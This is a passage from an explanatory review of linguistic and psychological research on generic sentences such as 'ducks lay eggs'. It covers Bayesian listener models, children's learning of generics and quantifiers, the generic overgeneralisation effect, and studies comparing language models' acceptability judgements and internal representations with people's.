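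Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal therefore asked for the minimum directly in *Asymmetry Effects in Generic and Quantified Generalizations*. One group gave the lowest percentage of animals that must have a property for a sentence to be true. Another group assumed the sentence was true and estimated the percentage that had the property. Both groups could choose any whole number from 0 to 100. In the first study, with 114 participants and harmless properties such as red feathers, the estimates for "most", "some", "usually" and "typically" were each about ten points above the minimum. The gap for generics was smaller and not statistically significant. In the second study, with 104 participants and properties such as "deadly red feathers", the gap was significant for every expression, including generics.

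These results are good evidence that other expressions share the asymmetry. They are weaker evidence of how large it is for generics, because each participant judged only one generic. The two methods also gave conflicting results about what generics require. Reuter's participants set a higher minimum for generics than for "most", but many of Cimpian's participants accepted generics at levels where "most" would be false. People may be stricter when they name a minimum than when they judge a particular case.

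Reuter and colleagues think hearers estimate prevalence from how speakers typically use an expression, rather than from the minimum that would make it true. A shopper whose roommate texts "get me some lemons" will buy several, even though one lemon might satisfy the request. If only two cereal boxes in 100,000 contained a toy, the slogan "some of our cereal boxes have a toy" would be strictly true, but parents would have reason to feel misled.

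### A model of the listener

Typical use doesn't by itself explain why people expect nearly all lorches to have purple feathers but nobody expects nearly all mosquitoes to carry malaria. *The Language of Generalization* (Tessler and Goodman, 2019) offers an explanation that gives numerical predictions. It uses a Bayesian model, which represents beliefs as probabilities and calculates how new information should change them.

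In this model, prevalence (p) is how likely the listener thinks the next member of the category is to have the property, rather than the share of existing members that have it. For example, even if all nine Supreme Court justices had even social security numbers, people would give the next justice only a 50 per cent chance of having one. And if Mary's job is to handle mail from Antarctica, people expect her to handle the next letter from there even if none has ever arrived.

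The calculation begins with the prior, P(p), which represents what the listener believes about how prevalence varies across comparable kinds before hearing the generic. A listener who has never heard of lorches still knows that in many kinds of animal no member lays eggs, and that in most of the others about half do.

"Some lorches lay eggs" is true if p, the proportion of lorches that lay eggs, is above 0, and "most lorches lay eggs" is true if p is above 0.5. Tessler and Goodman give the generic "lorches lay eggs" a threshold too, but an unknown one, θ. They compare it to the word "tall", which has no fixed cut-off and requires different heights of people and buildings. The listener in their model treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

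Finally, the listener updates the prior. A prevalence of 0.8 exceeds 80 per cent of the possible thresholds, whereas a prevalence of 0.1 exceeds only 10 per cent of them. The probability that the generic is true at prevalence p is therefore p itself, which gives

P(p | generic) ∝ p × P(p)

The listener multiplies the prior probability of each prevalence by that prevalence, then rescales the results to add up to one. These rescaled values are called the posterior. The table shows the calculation for two properties, using invented priors with roughly the shapes Tessler and Goodman describe.

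| Property | Prevalence within a kind | Prior: share of kinds | Prior × prevalence | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lays eggs | 0% | 60% | 0 | 0% |
| | 40% | 10% | 0.04 | 20% |
| | 50% | 20% | 0.10 | 50% |
| | 60% | 10% | 0.06 | 30% |
| Carries malaria | 0% | 90% | 0 | 0% |
| | 1% | 7% | 0.0007 | 26% |
| | 5% | 2% | 0.0010 | 37% |
| | 10% | 1% | 0.0010 | 37% |

A listener with these priors who hears "lorches lay eggs" will estimate on average that 51 per cent of lorches do. If the same listener hears "lorches carry malaria", the average estimate is only 6 per cent. Both sentences have the same grammar and the same unknown threshold, so the difference comes from the priors.

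Purple feathers have a different kind of prior. Most kinds of animal have none, but where they do occur, nearly every member usually has them. Suppose no members have purple feathers in 91 per cent of kinds, half do in 2 per cent (perhaps because only one sex is purple) and all do in 7 per cent. After hearing the generic, a listener with this prior would estimate an average prevalence of 94 per cent, close to what Cimpian's participants said. A listener who knew nothing relevant and thought every prevalence equally likely beforehand would estimate only 67 per cent. On this account, the near-universal estimates depend heavily on what people know about the colouring of animals. The model can also explain why Cimpian and colleagues found a weaker asymmetry for accidental properties such as muddy feathers, since it is rare for every member of a species to be muddy.

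### The speaker's choice

Tessler and Goodman treat accepting a generic as a decision about whether to say it to someone who doesn't know the facts. A speaker who believes the prevalence is p can say the generic, which updates the listener's prior over prevalence to a posterior, or stay silent, which leaves the prior unchanged. The speaker favours whichever option makes the listener assign more probability to p.

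With a uniform threshold, the generic multiplies the probability of the true prevalence by p/m, where m is the average prevalence across comparable kinds. The chance that the speaker uses the generic is therefore

p^λ / (p^λ + m^λ)

where λ measures how consistently the speaker picks the better option. Whatever the value of λ, the speaker leans towards the generic when p is above m and against it when p is below m. The ratio p/m is closely related to cue validity, which is p/m multiplied by how common the category is.

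The next table applies the formula with λ set to 1 and the priors above, assuming that half the members of every kind are female.

| Generic | Average across kinds | Listener's estimate | Speaker believes | Chance of using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorches have purple feathers | 8% | 94% | 30% | 79% |
| Robins lay eggs | 20% | 51% | 50% | 71% |
| Robins are female | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Mosquitoes carry malaria | 0.3% | 6% | 5% | 95% |

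The model explains why "Robins lay eggs" sounds better than "Robins are female" without restricting either sentence to one sex. "Robins are female" tells the listener nothing new, so a speaker has no reason to say it, even though it isn't misleading. Consistent with this, people tend to rate such sentences in the middle of the scale rather than as "false".

The asymmetry also follows from the equations. A speaker begins to favour the generic once prevalence passes the average, m, but the listener's estimate is m plus the variance of the prior divided by m. This gap grows with the variation in prevalence among comparable kinds. It is huge for purple feathers, because in most species either all members have them or none do, and almost zero for the sex ratio, which hardly varies.

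High prevalence doesn't guarantee that people will accept a generic claim either. Tessler and Goodman assume for illustration that 95 per cent of sharks don't eat people. Almost no other animals eat people, so a listener who heard "sharks don't eat people" would conclude that no sharks do. Their model therefore gives the speaker only about a 40 per cent chance of using the sentence.

### How well the model fits people's judgements

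Tessler and Goodman tested the model on three kinds of generalisation. For generics, they collected judgements of thirty sentences about familiar categories and separately measured how common people believed the properties were in those categories and in others. For habits, they told participants how often someone had done something, for instance that John ran three times in the last two months, and asked about sentences such as "John runs". For causes, they changed what participants believed about invented herbs before asking about sentences such as "Herb X makes wugs sleepy".

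The predictions matched people's judgements very closely in all three studies. They were more accurate than the predictions of a fixed-threshold version and of statistical models based on prevalence or cue validity. The herb study is especially informative because the researchers controlled the background beliefs. With familiar sentences, someone who has often heard that mosquitoes carry malaria may overestimate how many do, so the measured beliefs may partly result from the generic they are supposed to explain.

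The model fits some judgements from other studies less well. Ryu's participants estimated that 69 per cent of engineers are male. If the average share of men across occupations is about half, the model predicts that people will lean towards accepting "engineers are male", but people firmly rejected it.

The model's predictions also depend on which kinds the listener compares. "Robins lay eggs" does well in the table because the prior covers all animals, most of which supposedly don't lay eggs. But every bird species lays eggs, so if the listener compares robins only with other birds, the average prevalence rises to about half and the sentence becomes as uninformative as "robins are female". People nevertheless accept "ducks lay eggs" almost without reservation, and Ryu and colleagues compared ducks with other birds. The model needs an independent account of which comparison people make.

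### Does content matter beyond the prior?

Tessler and Goodman hold that the content of a property affects whether people accept a claim only by changing their beliefs about prevalence. A dangerous property may be rare in most kinds, which lowers the average that a category has to exceed. It may also lead people to overestimate how common it is in the category itself. In a 1978 experiment, Rothbart and colleagues found similar overestimates for people who commit crimes, but also for people taller than six foot five, so danger may matter less than being memorable.

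Van Rooij's *Generics and typicality* (2018) explains the asymmetry differently. As in his work with Schulz, whether people accept a generic depends on how much more common the property is in the category than in its alternatives. He compares this with experiments in which rats learned to associate a tone with a shock. A shock followed the tone only about 12 per cent of the time, but the rats still learned the association because shocks were even rarer without the tone. On his account, hearers then mistake a property that is representative of the category for one that is probable in it, and so overestimate how common it is.

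Van Rooij and Schulz's theory predicts that hearers will give higher estimates of how common a property is when it is dangerous, because fear should make the property more representative. Tessler and Goodman's model predicts lower estimates, because dangerous properties are rare in other kinds. Cella and colleagues compared dangerous properties such as "carry a deadly virus" with neutral ones such as "hide underground", and people gave lower estimates after reading the dangerous generics. This favours Tessler and Goodman's model, although Cimpian and colleagues had found no such difference.

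Another of Cella's results counts against them. In a separate study, participants learned that three members of a group had a property and judged how many others shared it. They generalised more widely about animals than about people, but after a generic, estimates for the two did not differ. In the model, hearing a generic has the same effect as learning that one randomly chosen member has the property, since both multiply the prior by p, so beliefs that affect conclusions from three examples should normally affect conclusions from a generic too. Estimates near the top of the scale leave little room for a difference, but people may also treat a generic as stronger evidence than a single example.

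Hearers also draw conclusions that a percentage can't express. People agree that having stripes is one aspect of being a tiger, but not that carrying malaria is one aspect of being a mosquito. They also think that dogs are supposed to have four legs, so a three-legged dog is missing something. Tessler and Goodman accept that two properties could have the same pattern of prevalence and equally acceptable generics, yet lead hearers to different conclusions of this sort. Their model predicts how common a hearer will think a property is, but not whether the hearer will think it belongs to the kind.

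### What the speaker and hearer take for granted

On Tessler and Goodman's account, a generic communicates successfully only if the speaker and hearer have similar beliefs about comparable kinds. A doctor who says "mosquitoes carry malaria" may expect the listener to know that infections are rare in any species. A listener who had never heard of malaria and took it for a bodily feature like purple feathers would use the wrong prior and, with the numbers above, conclude that 94 per cent of mosquitoes carry it instead of 6 per cent.

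A listener can revise an estimate when the speaker adds information. After "Elephants live in Africa", a listener in the model concludes that most elephants do, and perhaps all. If the speaker adds "and Asia", the listener infers that some live in Africa and others in Asia, because an individual elephant doesn't live on both continents. The threshold was uncertain, so the listener can lower the estimate without deciding that the first statement was false.

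Speakers also have more options than the model includes. In the table, a speaker who knows that 30 per cent of lorches have purple feathers will probably use the generic because the only alternative is silence, even though the listener will then believe that 94 per cent do. A real speaker could say "about a third". Similarly, Neufeld and colleagues point out that someone who knows that 52 per cent of lorches have blue feathers may agree that "most" is true but would do better to say "roughly half".

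In *Generics and Quantified Generalizations*, Reuter and colleagues had participants choose between generic and quantified sentences. According to Neufeld and colleagues' review, participants who wanted to inform the listener tended to choose the sentence whose implied prevalence best matched the real figure. When their goals conflicted with the listener's, they chose sentences of both kinds that would mislead the listener in their favour. A hearer therefore has reason to ask why a speaker left out the quantity. A host who says "sharks attack swimmers" may expect the guests to know that attacks are rare, or may be trying to keep them out of the water.

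## How do children learn to read generics, and are generics the mind's default?

Adults who hear "sharks attack swimmers" can draw on what they know about animals and about why people say things. Small children know far less about either, yet they use and understand generics by about two and a half, years before they master "most". Some psychologists conclude that generics express the mind's basic way of generalising, and that "all" and "most" take extra effort, which people don't always make.

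### What toddlers hear and understand

Generics are a small but regular part of what parents say to toddlers. Gelman and Tardif (1998) studied caregivers talking to children aged 19 to 23 months in English and in Mandarin, where speakers mark generics less consistently. *Storybooks aren't just for fun* (Nyhout and O'Neill, 2014) reports their finding that generics made up 4.7 per cent of utterances when parents and toddlers looked at picture books, and less when they played with toys. One explanation is that a picture of a bear can easily stand for bears in general, whereas a toy bear is itself an individual object. Nyhout and O'Neill recorded 25 mothers sharing two books with their toddlers, one with a story and one with animals on blank pages. The mothers used generics about equally often with both. They also expressed general facts in the singular, such as "he says roar" about a lion in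 a picture, so a toddler can't rely on grammar alone to tell which remarks are about the whole kind.

Grammar still helps children recognize generics. Gelman and Raman (2003) showed children two penguins, told them "Here are two birds", and asked either "Can birds fly?" or "Can the birds fly?" According to *Generalizing About Striking Properties*, four-year-olds answered much as adults did, mostly saying yes to the first question and no to the second. They could therefore accept a generic while looking at two exceptions to it. Gelman and Raman found that even two-year-olds were sensitive to "the".

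Children seem to start applying generics to new individuals slightly later. Graham, Nayer and Gelman (2011) found that children of 30 months, but not of 24 months, used the difference between generic and specific sentences to draw conclusions about unfamiliar kinds. The younger children may have understood the sentences but been unable to draw conclusions from them. In a later experiment, Graham and colleagues told 30-month-olds "Blicks drink ketchup", "These blicks drink ketchup" or just "Look at this". The generic made the children more willing to act out ketchup-drinking with other blicks, even though animals don't normally drink ketchup.

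Sometimes a sentence doesn't show whether it is generic. Someone who points at two birds and says "They are afraid of mice" may mean those two or birds in general. Cimpian and Markman (2008), in *Preschool children's use of cues to generic meaning*, found that three- and four-year-olds used both the surrounding words and their existing knowledge to decide. Only the four-year-olds also used the social context. When the surrounding words conflicted with what the children already knew, the four-year-olds went by the words, but the three-year-olds showed no preference for either.

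### Lions, manes and counterexamples

Five-year-olds already judge whether a generic is true by more than prevalence. Brandone, Cimpian and colleagues, in *Do Lions Have Manes?* (2012), asked 14 children to help an alien learn about animals on Earth. The questions came in pairs such as "Do lions have manes?" and "Are lions boys?", and the children could answer "definitely yes", "definitely no" or "a little yes, a little no". The researchers then checked what each child knew, for example by asking whether boy lions and girl lions have manes, and excluded any pair for which the child didn't know the facts. The children answered "definitely yes" to 76 per cent of the questions about features such as manes and 46 per cent of the questions about sex. For 14 undergraduates, the figures were 65 and 21 per cent.

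The two questions also differ in grammar, so the researchers asked 12 other children "Are lions animals with manes?" instead. The gap widened to 86 against 29 per cent, but this result rests on few answers because these children knew the relevant facts for fewer than half the pairs. Children may also say yes to "lions have manes" because they have often heard it. The researchers point out that the children usually said yes when asked whether girl tigers or boy tigers have stripes, which they had probably never heard anyone say, but accept that a strict test would need unfamiliar animals. The children did consider prevalence to some extent, as they rarely answered "definitely no" to "Are lions boys?"

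Chambers, Graham and Turner (2008) used unfamiliar animals to test whether a generic survives a counterexample. They told four-year-olds "These are pagons. Pagons are friendly", showed them an unfriendly pagon, and asked about another one. The children expected the new pagon to be friendly 65 per cent of the time. When the researchers had said "these pagons are friendly" instead, the figure was 27 per cent.

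### "All", "some" and "most"

Children take longer to learn quantifiers than generics. Hollander, Gelman and Star (2002) asked questions such as "Do girls have curly hair?", with and without "all" or "some" before the noun. Four-year-olds, like adults, said yes to the generic version more often than to the "all" version and less often than to the "some" version. Three-year-olds answered all three versions the way older participants answered the generic one. They seemed to ignore the quantifiers and treat every question as generic.

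In *Children's Developing Intuitions About the Truth Conditions and Implications of Novel Generics*, Brandone, Gelman and Hedglen (2015) asked 24 children aged four and five, 16 children aged seven to ten, and 16 adults to judge generics and statements with "most" about invented animals. A puppet made statements such as "Crullets have spots" about a picture of six crullets, and participants said whether it was right. When only two of the six animals had the feature, the youngest children accepted the generic 44 per cent of the time, the older children 25 per cent and the adults 31 per cent.

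In a second study, similar groups looked at four pictures of six animals each, in which none, two, four or all six had the feature. They chose the picture that best showed that "crullets have spots", or that most or all of them do. The table gives the share of choices for the picture in which all six had the feature.

| Age group | Generic | "Most" | "All" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 71% | 60% | 90% |
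| 7–11 | 93% | 73% | 100% |
| Adults | 98% | 2% | 100% |

By the age of four or five, children sometimes accept a generic on weak evidence but take it to cover nearly every member, as the adults in Cimpian's study did with lorches. The question may exaggerate how broadly they read it, since the "best" picture of a generalisation is one without exceptions. The preschoolers in both studies mostly handled "all" correctly, so the confusion that Hollander and colleagues found in three-year-olds has largely gone a year or two later.

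"Most" is harder, and even the older children treated it much like a generic. Brandone and colleagues suggest that children fall back on the generic interpretation when they don't fully understand a quantifier, but they also offer explanations that don't involve generics. To judge a sentence with "most", a child has to compare two quantities, and the word has confusing uses, since someone who "ate the most jellybeans" may have eaten only a small fraction of them. The groups were also small, so the lack of a clear difference between "most" and generics is weak evidence that the children gave them the same meaning.

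### Glippets and exceptions

For *Generalizing About Striking Properties*, Lazaridou-Chatzigoga, Katsos and Stockall chose mild striking properties, because examples such as sharks attacking swimmers would frighten four-year-olds. They showed clay creatures to 32 London children aged four and five. A puppet told half the children ordinary facts, such as "Glippets love to run through parks", and the other half striking ones, such as "Glippets love to smash through walls". The children then saw another glippet and said whether it loved to do the same. In a second experiment, with 32 other children, the puppet first pointed out one or three glippets that didn't love to do it. Adults did both experiments online, 140 in the first and 152 in the second. The table shows how often participants extended the property to the new creature.

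| Exceptions shown | Children, ordinary | Children, striking | Adults, ordinary | Adults, striking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 63% | 96% | 90% |
| One | 64% | 42% | 71% | 56% |
| Three | 63% | 19% | 55% | 38% |

Both age groups extended striking properties less often than ordinary ones. Based on Leslie's theory, the researchers had expected three exceptions to weaken a striking generalisation less than an ordinary one. Among adults, they weakened both about equally. Among children, the extra exceptions seemed to matter only for striking properties, but each condition had only eight children, and their answers overall did not reliably differ from guessing.

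These results fit Tessler and Goodman's model, in which a hearer combines the generic with prior beliefs about how common such properties are. A separate group of 38 adults, who had not heard the generics, rated how likely the creatures were to have each property. The ordinary properties averaged 64 out of 100 and the striking ones 32. Hearing the generic raised adults' expectations of both, but the striking properties started lower.

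The study tested what people infer from a generic, not when they accept one, so it doesn't refute Leslie's claim that people accept generics about rare dangers. Many of the striking properties it used, such as loving to play with snakes, also posed no threat to others. The study does suggest that a striking generic need not make people think the property is widespread. Neufeld and colleagues add that someone may stay out of the water because an attack would be so terrible, even while knowing that it is unlikely.

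### The case for a default

The generics-as-default hypothesis, developed mainly by Leslie and Gelman, holds that generics express the mind's most basic way of generalising. On this view, people have to override that default to understand "all" or "most", and when they fail they treat the quantified sentence as a generic. Supporters say the hypothesis explains four observations better than any other: children learn generics early, languages have no word that marks them, people remember quantified sentences as generics, and adults accept false sentences such as "all ducks lay eggs".

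It is surprising that children learn generics early, because the rules for them are so hard to state. Two-year-olds handle generic sentences that theorists still argue about, while seven-year-olds struggle with "most", which has a simple definition. If generics express a way of thinking that children already have, there is little to learn. According to Neufeld and colleagues, Kirkpatrick (2024) objects that children acquire many other operators along a similar path, including adverbs of quantity such as "usually" and "always". If he is right, early acquisition can't show that generics have a special status.

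The second observation is that few languages, if any, have a spoken word for Gen. Leslie explains this by saying that a system needs no instruction to do what it does anyway, so a language needs a word for "all" but not for Gen. *How are Generics Defaults?* (2026), a conference abstract, accepts that generics are defaults but denies that this explains why they are easy. English speakers add "-ed" to form the past tense unless they have memorised an exception, such as "thought". The exceptions need special instructions, yet people generally process them faster than regular forms. The missing word may show that languages can leave Gen unspoken, but it doesn't show that the quantifiers they do express, such as "all", take more effort to process.

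The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on generics reports that preschoolers and adults, in both English and Spanish, often recall quantified sentences as generics but seldom do the reverse. Some of this asymmetry could come from the form of the sentences rather than from how people think, because forgetting one word turns "most bears eat ants" into "bears eat ants", while the opposite mistake requires adding a word. Peters, Krauss and Braganza (2022) also object that if people automatically turned quantified claims into generics, hearing that some women are good at maths should often lead them to conclude that women are good at maths, which doesn't commonly happen.

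### Do all ducks lay eggs?

The fourth observation has received the most scrutiny. Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg (2011) asked adults to judge sentences beginning with "all". Neufeld and colleagues report that the participants accepted 78 per cent of sentences like "all tigers have stripes" and 51 per cent of sentences like "all ducks lay eggs", but only 13 per cent of sentences like "all books are paperbacks". The participants seemed to accept a false "all" sentence when the matching generic was true. Leslie and colleagues called this the generic overgeneralisation effect, and other researchers have since looked for it in language models.

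The team tested three other explanations for why participants accepted sentences like "all ducks lay eggs". The first was that participants had forgotten or never known that drakes don't lay eggs. Most did know, but acceptance fell from 51 to 19 per cent when the researchers asked about males first. The second was that participants were thinking of breeds, since every breed of duck lays eggs, but only one per cent of their paraphrases mentioned types. The third was that they were thinking only of females. When the researchers tried to prevent this by beginning with a statement such as "there are 431 million ducks in the world", acceptance fell to 30 per cent. Two of these measures greatly reduced the effect, but none removed it.

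*A New Look at the 'Generic Overgeneralisation' Effect* points out that such explanations are compatible with one another. Leslie and colleagues controlled for them one at a time, so the explanations combined might still account for the effect. Lazaridou-Chatzigoga and colleagues add that "all" is an unusually loose word. People use it to exaggerate, and also to describe a group collectively, so "all ducks lay eggs" may mean that ducks as a group produce eggs. "All books are paperbacks" is harder to read this way, which may be why so few people accept it.

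Their main objection is that people constantly restrict quantifiers to whatever is relevant. In "There was rhubarb in the pie. Everyone developed a rash", "everyone" means the people who ate the pie. Some quantifiers are more strictly tied to context than others. "Each tiger" and "all the tigers" must refer to tigers already under discussion, whereas "all tigers" need not. If people replaced quantified sentences with generics, they should make about the same number of mistakes with all three.

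Lazaridou-Chatzigoga, Stockall and Katsos (2019) tested this by putting the sentences after short stories. One story, about three zoo tigers with white fur, makes exceptions to "tigers have stripes" hard to overlook. In several languages, people's errors varied with the quantifier in the way the restriction account predicts. Stories that drew attention to exceptions lowered acceptance of "all" sentences from 81 to 48 per cent, but of the matching generics only from 99 to 87 per cent, so people were not treating the two as equivalent. A defender of the default hypothesis could answer that a vivid exception helps people override the default, but that doesn't explain the differences between "all", "all the" and "each".

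The effect also depends on the task. Hollander and colleagues found it in three-year-olds but not in adults. In Brandone, Gelman and Hedglen's study, adults had the six animals in front of them and accepted "all" only when every animal had the feature. When those adults chose a picture, they gave nearly the same answers for generics as for "all", which could mean that people sometimes understand generics as universal claims rather than understanding universal claims as generics.

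### Two kinds of default

Children understand generics early, and both children and adults are sometimes careless with quantifiers, especially when judging familiar facts from memory. There is much less support for the original hypothesis that people interpret quantified sentences as generics unless they make an effort not to.

Even if generics are easier, psychologists still have to explain why. Leslie suggests that people understand generics through fast, automatic thinking and quantifiers through slow, deliberate thinking. *How are Generics Defaults?* objects that people also follow some logical rules quickly and unconsciously, and that calling a process automatic doesn't explain what makes it easy. It proposes that "tigers are striped" has a simpler mental structure. To understand it, a person attaches a property to a kind, whereas "all tigers are striped" requires comparing the set of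 tigers with the set of striped things. That comparison should be easier for a few visible objects than for every tiger in the world, and experiments with children have found that it is. This could explain why the preschoolers who looked at six crullets did well with "all".

All these theories are about how people generalise by default, whereas a default reading of a request is a guess about what the speaker wants. Cimpian and Markman's three-year-olds illustrate the difference. They could interpret a sentence as about a whole kind, but they didn't yet use the social context to judge whether the speaker meant it that way.

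A user who adds "all" to an order has probably done so on purpose, so adults' willingness to accept "all ducks lay eggs" is no reason to read unstated exceptions into "archive all newsletters." A belief about a kind also doesn't determine what belongs in a response. Few people who ask for a drawing of a duck expect it to include an egg, even though nearly everyone agrees that ducks lay eggs.

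## Do language models read generics as people do?

Generics are common in the text that language models learn from. In one collection, Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues found over three times as many generics as comparable sentences with any of eleven quantifiers, including "all", "most" and "usually". A model might therefore learn from the text to judge generics as people do. Researchers have tested this by asking models whether generics are acceptable, measuring how well models predict the wording of generics, and having models reason from generics or summarise research.

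### Early tests

The first results mostly showed models handling generics poorly. *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization* (Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2024) found that models sometimes had trouble reasoning about exceptions and that they overgeneralised, as people do when they accept "all ducks lay eggs".

Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024), in *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, asked seven small and medium-sized models whether generics such as "birds fly" were true. When a model accepted a generic, they gave it an example and asked again. Exceptions such as "penguins don't fly" made every model less likely to accept the generic, whereas people usually go on believing that birds fly after hearing about penguins. The models seemed to treat the exception as a counterexample to a universal claim.

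But examples that should have made no difference also changed the answers. Supporting examples such as "owls fly" significantly lowered agreement in all seven models. Unrelated ones, such as a remark about hoes, pushed it below 50 per cent in four, even though each model had just accepted every one of these generics. The models may have treated the repeated question as a sign that their first answer was wrong. If so, the experiment measured how readily the models change their answers when questioned again, as well as how they understand generics.

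### What quantity does a generic suggest to a model?

Researchers can avoid such problems by measuring a model's predictions instead of asking it questions. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so they can compare how well it predicts a sentence with and without a quantifier. Collacciani, Rambelli and Bolognesi tried both this method and direct questions in *Quantifying Generalizations* (2024). They found that models were not very sensitive to quantifiers but did adjust their answers when a generic came first.

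Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024), in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, argued that the problem lay in scoring the whole sentence. They scored only the words that express the property. For "tigers have stripes", they put "all", "most" or "some" in front and measured how surprising the model found "stripes" each time. The score for a quantifier q is

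H(q) = −(1/n) × the sum of log p(tᵢ | all the words before tᵢ)

where t₁ to tₙ are the n words, or pieces of words, that express the property. The quantifier with the lowest score fits best. Suppose a model gives "stripes" a probability of 0.20 after "all tigers have", 0.15 after "most tigers have" and 0.02 after "some tigers have". The scores are then 1.6, 1.9 and 3.9, so "all" fits best. When the researchers removed the quantifier from sentences that originally had one, this method chose the original more often than any other.

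The researchers applied the method to ConGen, their collection of 2,873 sentences from web pages and Reddit, of which 970 are generics. In three Mistral models, "all" and "most" each fitted about 40 per cent of the generics best, and "some" fitted about 18 per cent. In a much larger collection, the share for "some" was 23 per cent. The researchers call the generics that "some" fits best weak generics. Most of these seem to be unremarkable statements such as "plastics bind heavy metals", rather than the rare dangers, such as "mosquitoes carry malaria", on which theorists have built much of their case.

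The figure of roughly 20 per cent is only an estimate, because the method measures which wording makes a phrase predictable, and predictability depends on more than the facts. For example, the method assigned "some" to "ocean currents carry water over long distances", although carrying water is what currents do.

The researchers also tested whether context matters, as Sterken's theory predicts. Adding about twenty words or word pieces of preceding text made the method about 20 per cent better at recognising that the writer had used a generic. Sentences with quantifiers benefited less, and text from unrelated documents didn't help. But the context hardly changed how often "all", "most" or "some" fitted best. Context helped to predict that a writer would generalise without a quantifier, but Sterken makes the stronger claim that it determines how many members the generic covers.

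A further test used 504 stereotypes about real and invented groups. The model usually chose "all" for negative stereotypes and "most" for positive ones. Rewording names such as "Catalans" as "people who are Catalan" shifted its choices towards "some" for negative stereotypes about real groups. A version with extra training to follow instructions also chose "all" less often for real groups, but it still chose "all" much of the time for negative claims about invented ones. The extra training may have made the model more careful about familiar groups without changing how it generalises about unfamiliar ones.

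All this work matches generics to the closest quantifier, but a generic may not express a quantity at all. Cilleruelo Calderón, Almotahari and colleagues (2026), in *Generics are not quantificational*, compared thousands of natural generics with quantified sentences. They found that models' word probabilities reflect many known facts about the meanings of quantifiers, but also systematic differences between generics and their quantified counterparts. They concluded that generics don't contain a hidden quantifier. This is open to dispute, since differences in word patterns might arise because writers choose generics for style or emphasis. But if they are right, a model that replaces "ticks carry Lyme disease" with "some ticks carry Lyme disease" changes the meaning, even though the new sentence is true.

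### Which generics do models accept?

Abassy and colleagues made the most detailed comparison between models and people. They tested six small models, four larger ones that answer directly (including OpenAI's GPT-4.1), and two that can reason at length before answering (Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Flash). Each model rated the 84 generics that Ryu's participants had rated and 732 natural ones from ConGen. The questions about acceptability, prevalence and cue validity followed the wording Ryu's team had used with people.

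On the 64 sentences that attribute a property to a category, the correlation between the models' acceptability ratings and people's ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. Gemma 2 9B, a small model, matched people best. The two reasoning models scored only 0.58 and 0.68, although their estimates of prevalence, such as how many ducks lay eggs, were as close to people's as any model's. A model's prevalence estimates can therefore be close to people's even when its ratings of which generics are acceptable differ from theirs.

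People give prevalence less weight when cue validity is high, as Ryu's equation shows. Abassy and colleagues estimated this effect in four ways for each model. Of the 48 estimates, 43 were in the same direction as people's, but only 14 were statistically significant, all in that direction. Each model's own estimates of prevalence and cue validity explained between 3 and 42 per cent of the variation in its acceptability ratings, compared with 55 per cent for people. Part of that gap is noise, because each model gave a single whole number per sentence, while the human figures are averages over many participants.

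The researchers then added four more factors. Two came from psychology: how characteristic the property is of the kind, and how striking it is. The other two, whether the sentence is factually accurate and whether it claims too much, came from the small models' explanations of their ratings. Explanations that ended in rejection often contained words such as "incorrect", "misleading" and "all", while those that ended in acceptance contained words such as "correct" and "known". The researchers had every model rate each sentence on these last two factors.

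Eleven of the twelve models rated Ryu's property sentences as more acceptable when they rated the property as characteristic. In most of the larger and reasoning models, prevalence and cue validity explained only 3 to 24 per cent of the variation, and adding the two psychological factors raised this to between 33 and 50 per cent. Seven models passed a stricter test by rating properties like laying eggs, for ducks, as more characteristic than properties like having a radio, for cars, after allowing for how common each property was. The other five models' ratings may not have measured characteristicness very well.

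Every model recognised striking properties, rating generics such as "mosquitoes carry malaria" at least two points more alarming than the others on a seven-point scale. But this made the models almost no more likely to accept the sentences, even when the property was rare, which is when Leslie's theory predicts that danger should help most. It isn't clear that people differ much from the models in this respect, since danger had only small effects in the experiments with alien groups and Galápagos animals.

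Perceived accuracy had the largest effect on acceptability in almost every model. For the natural generics about properties, a one standard deviation increase in rated accuracy went with a 0.21 to 0.72 standard deviation increase in acceptability, with the other factors held constant. Much of the influence of prevalence and characteristicness overlapped with that of accuracy, because the models rated sentences about common or characteristic properties as more accurate, and accurate sentences as more acceptable.

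Some of this is unsurprising, since asking how accurate a sentence is resembles asking how acceptable it is. The models did distinguish the two questions, rejecting up to a quarter of the sentences they rated as accurate. But nobody has asked people to rate the accuracy of these sentences, so the study shows that accuracy matters a great deal in the models' judgments, but not that it matters more than it does in people's.

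The models differed most clearly from people on particular groups of sentences. They agreed with people that most engineers are male, yet rated "engineers are male" inaccurate and overreaching. People also reject that sentence, but the models went further and treated a common stereotype as a false claim. Almost every model also rejected "ducks are female" and "lions are male", about which people are nearly neutral. Five of the six small models rejected "knives cut people", although all six rated it accurate. Abassy and colleagues suggest that safety training may make small models reluctant to endorse blunt statements about harm.

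All the sentences were in English and appeared without context, and the study wasn't designed to test generics about social groups, although a few of Ryu's items concern people. The natural generics have no human ratings, so the researchers could check whether models followed the pattern found in people on those sentences, but not whether they agreed with people about each one. Natural generics are also harder to rate. They average nearly 17 words in the collection by Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues, while examples in the literature usually have fewer than five. For sentences that place one category in another, the models' prevalence estimates correlated at 0.92 on Ryu's items but only 0.57 on ConGen's, which include claims such as "rabbits are hind gut fermenters".

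### Changing a model's internal state

These ratings show which factors go together with acceptance, but not whether a model uses those factors. To find out, Abassy and colleagues intervened in the workings of the six small models. As a model reads, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. The researchers recorded these lists while a model read questions about one factor, such as prevalence, and worked out the direction in which the numbers changed as the model's rating of that factor rose. They then gave the model a question about acceptability, shifted its numbers along that direction and checked whether its answer changed.

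A shift towards higher accuracy raised the acceptability rating by 0.6 to 2.5 points per unit, depending on the model, while an equally large shift in a random direction changed it by at most 0.11. Shifts towards higher prevalence, cue validity and characteristicness also raised the rating. A shift towards overreach ("claims too much") lowered it in every model, which is evidence that the shifts did not just make the models give higher numbers whatever the question.

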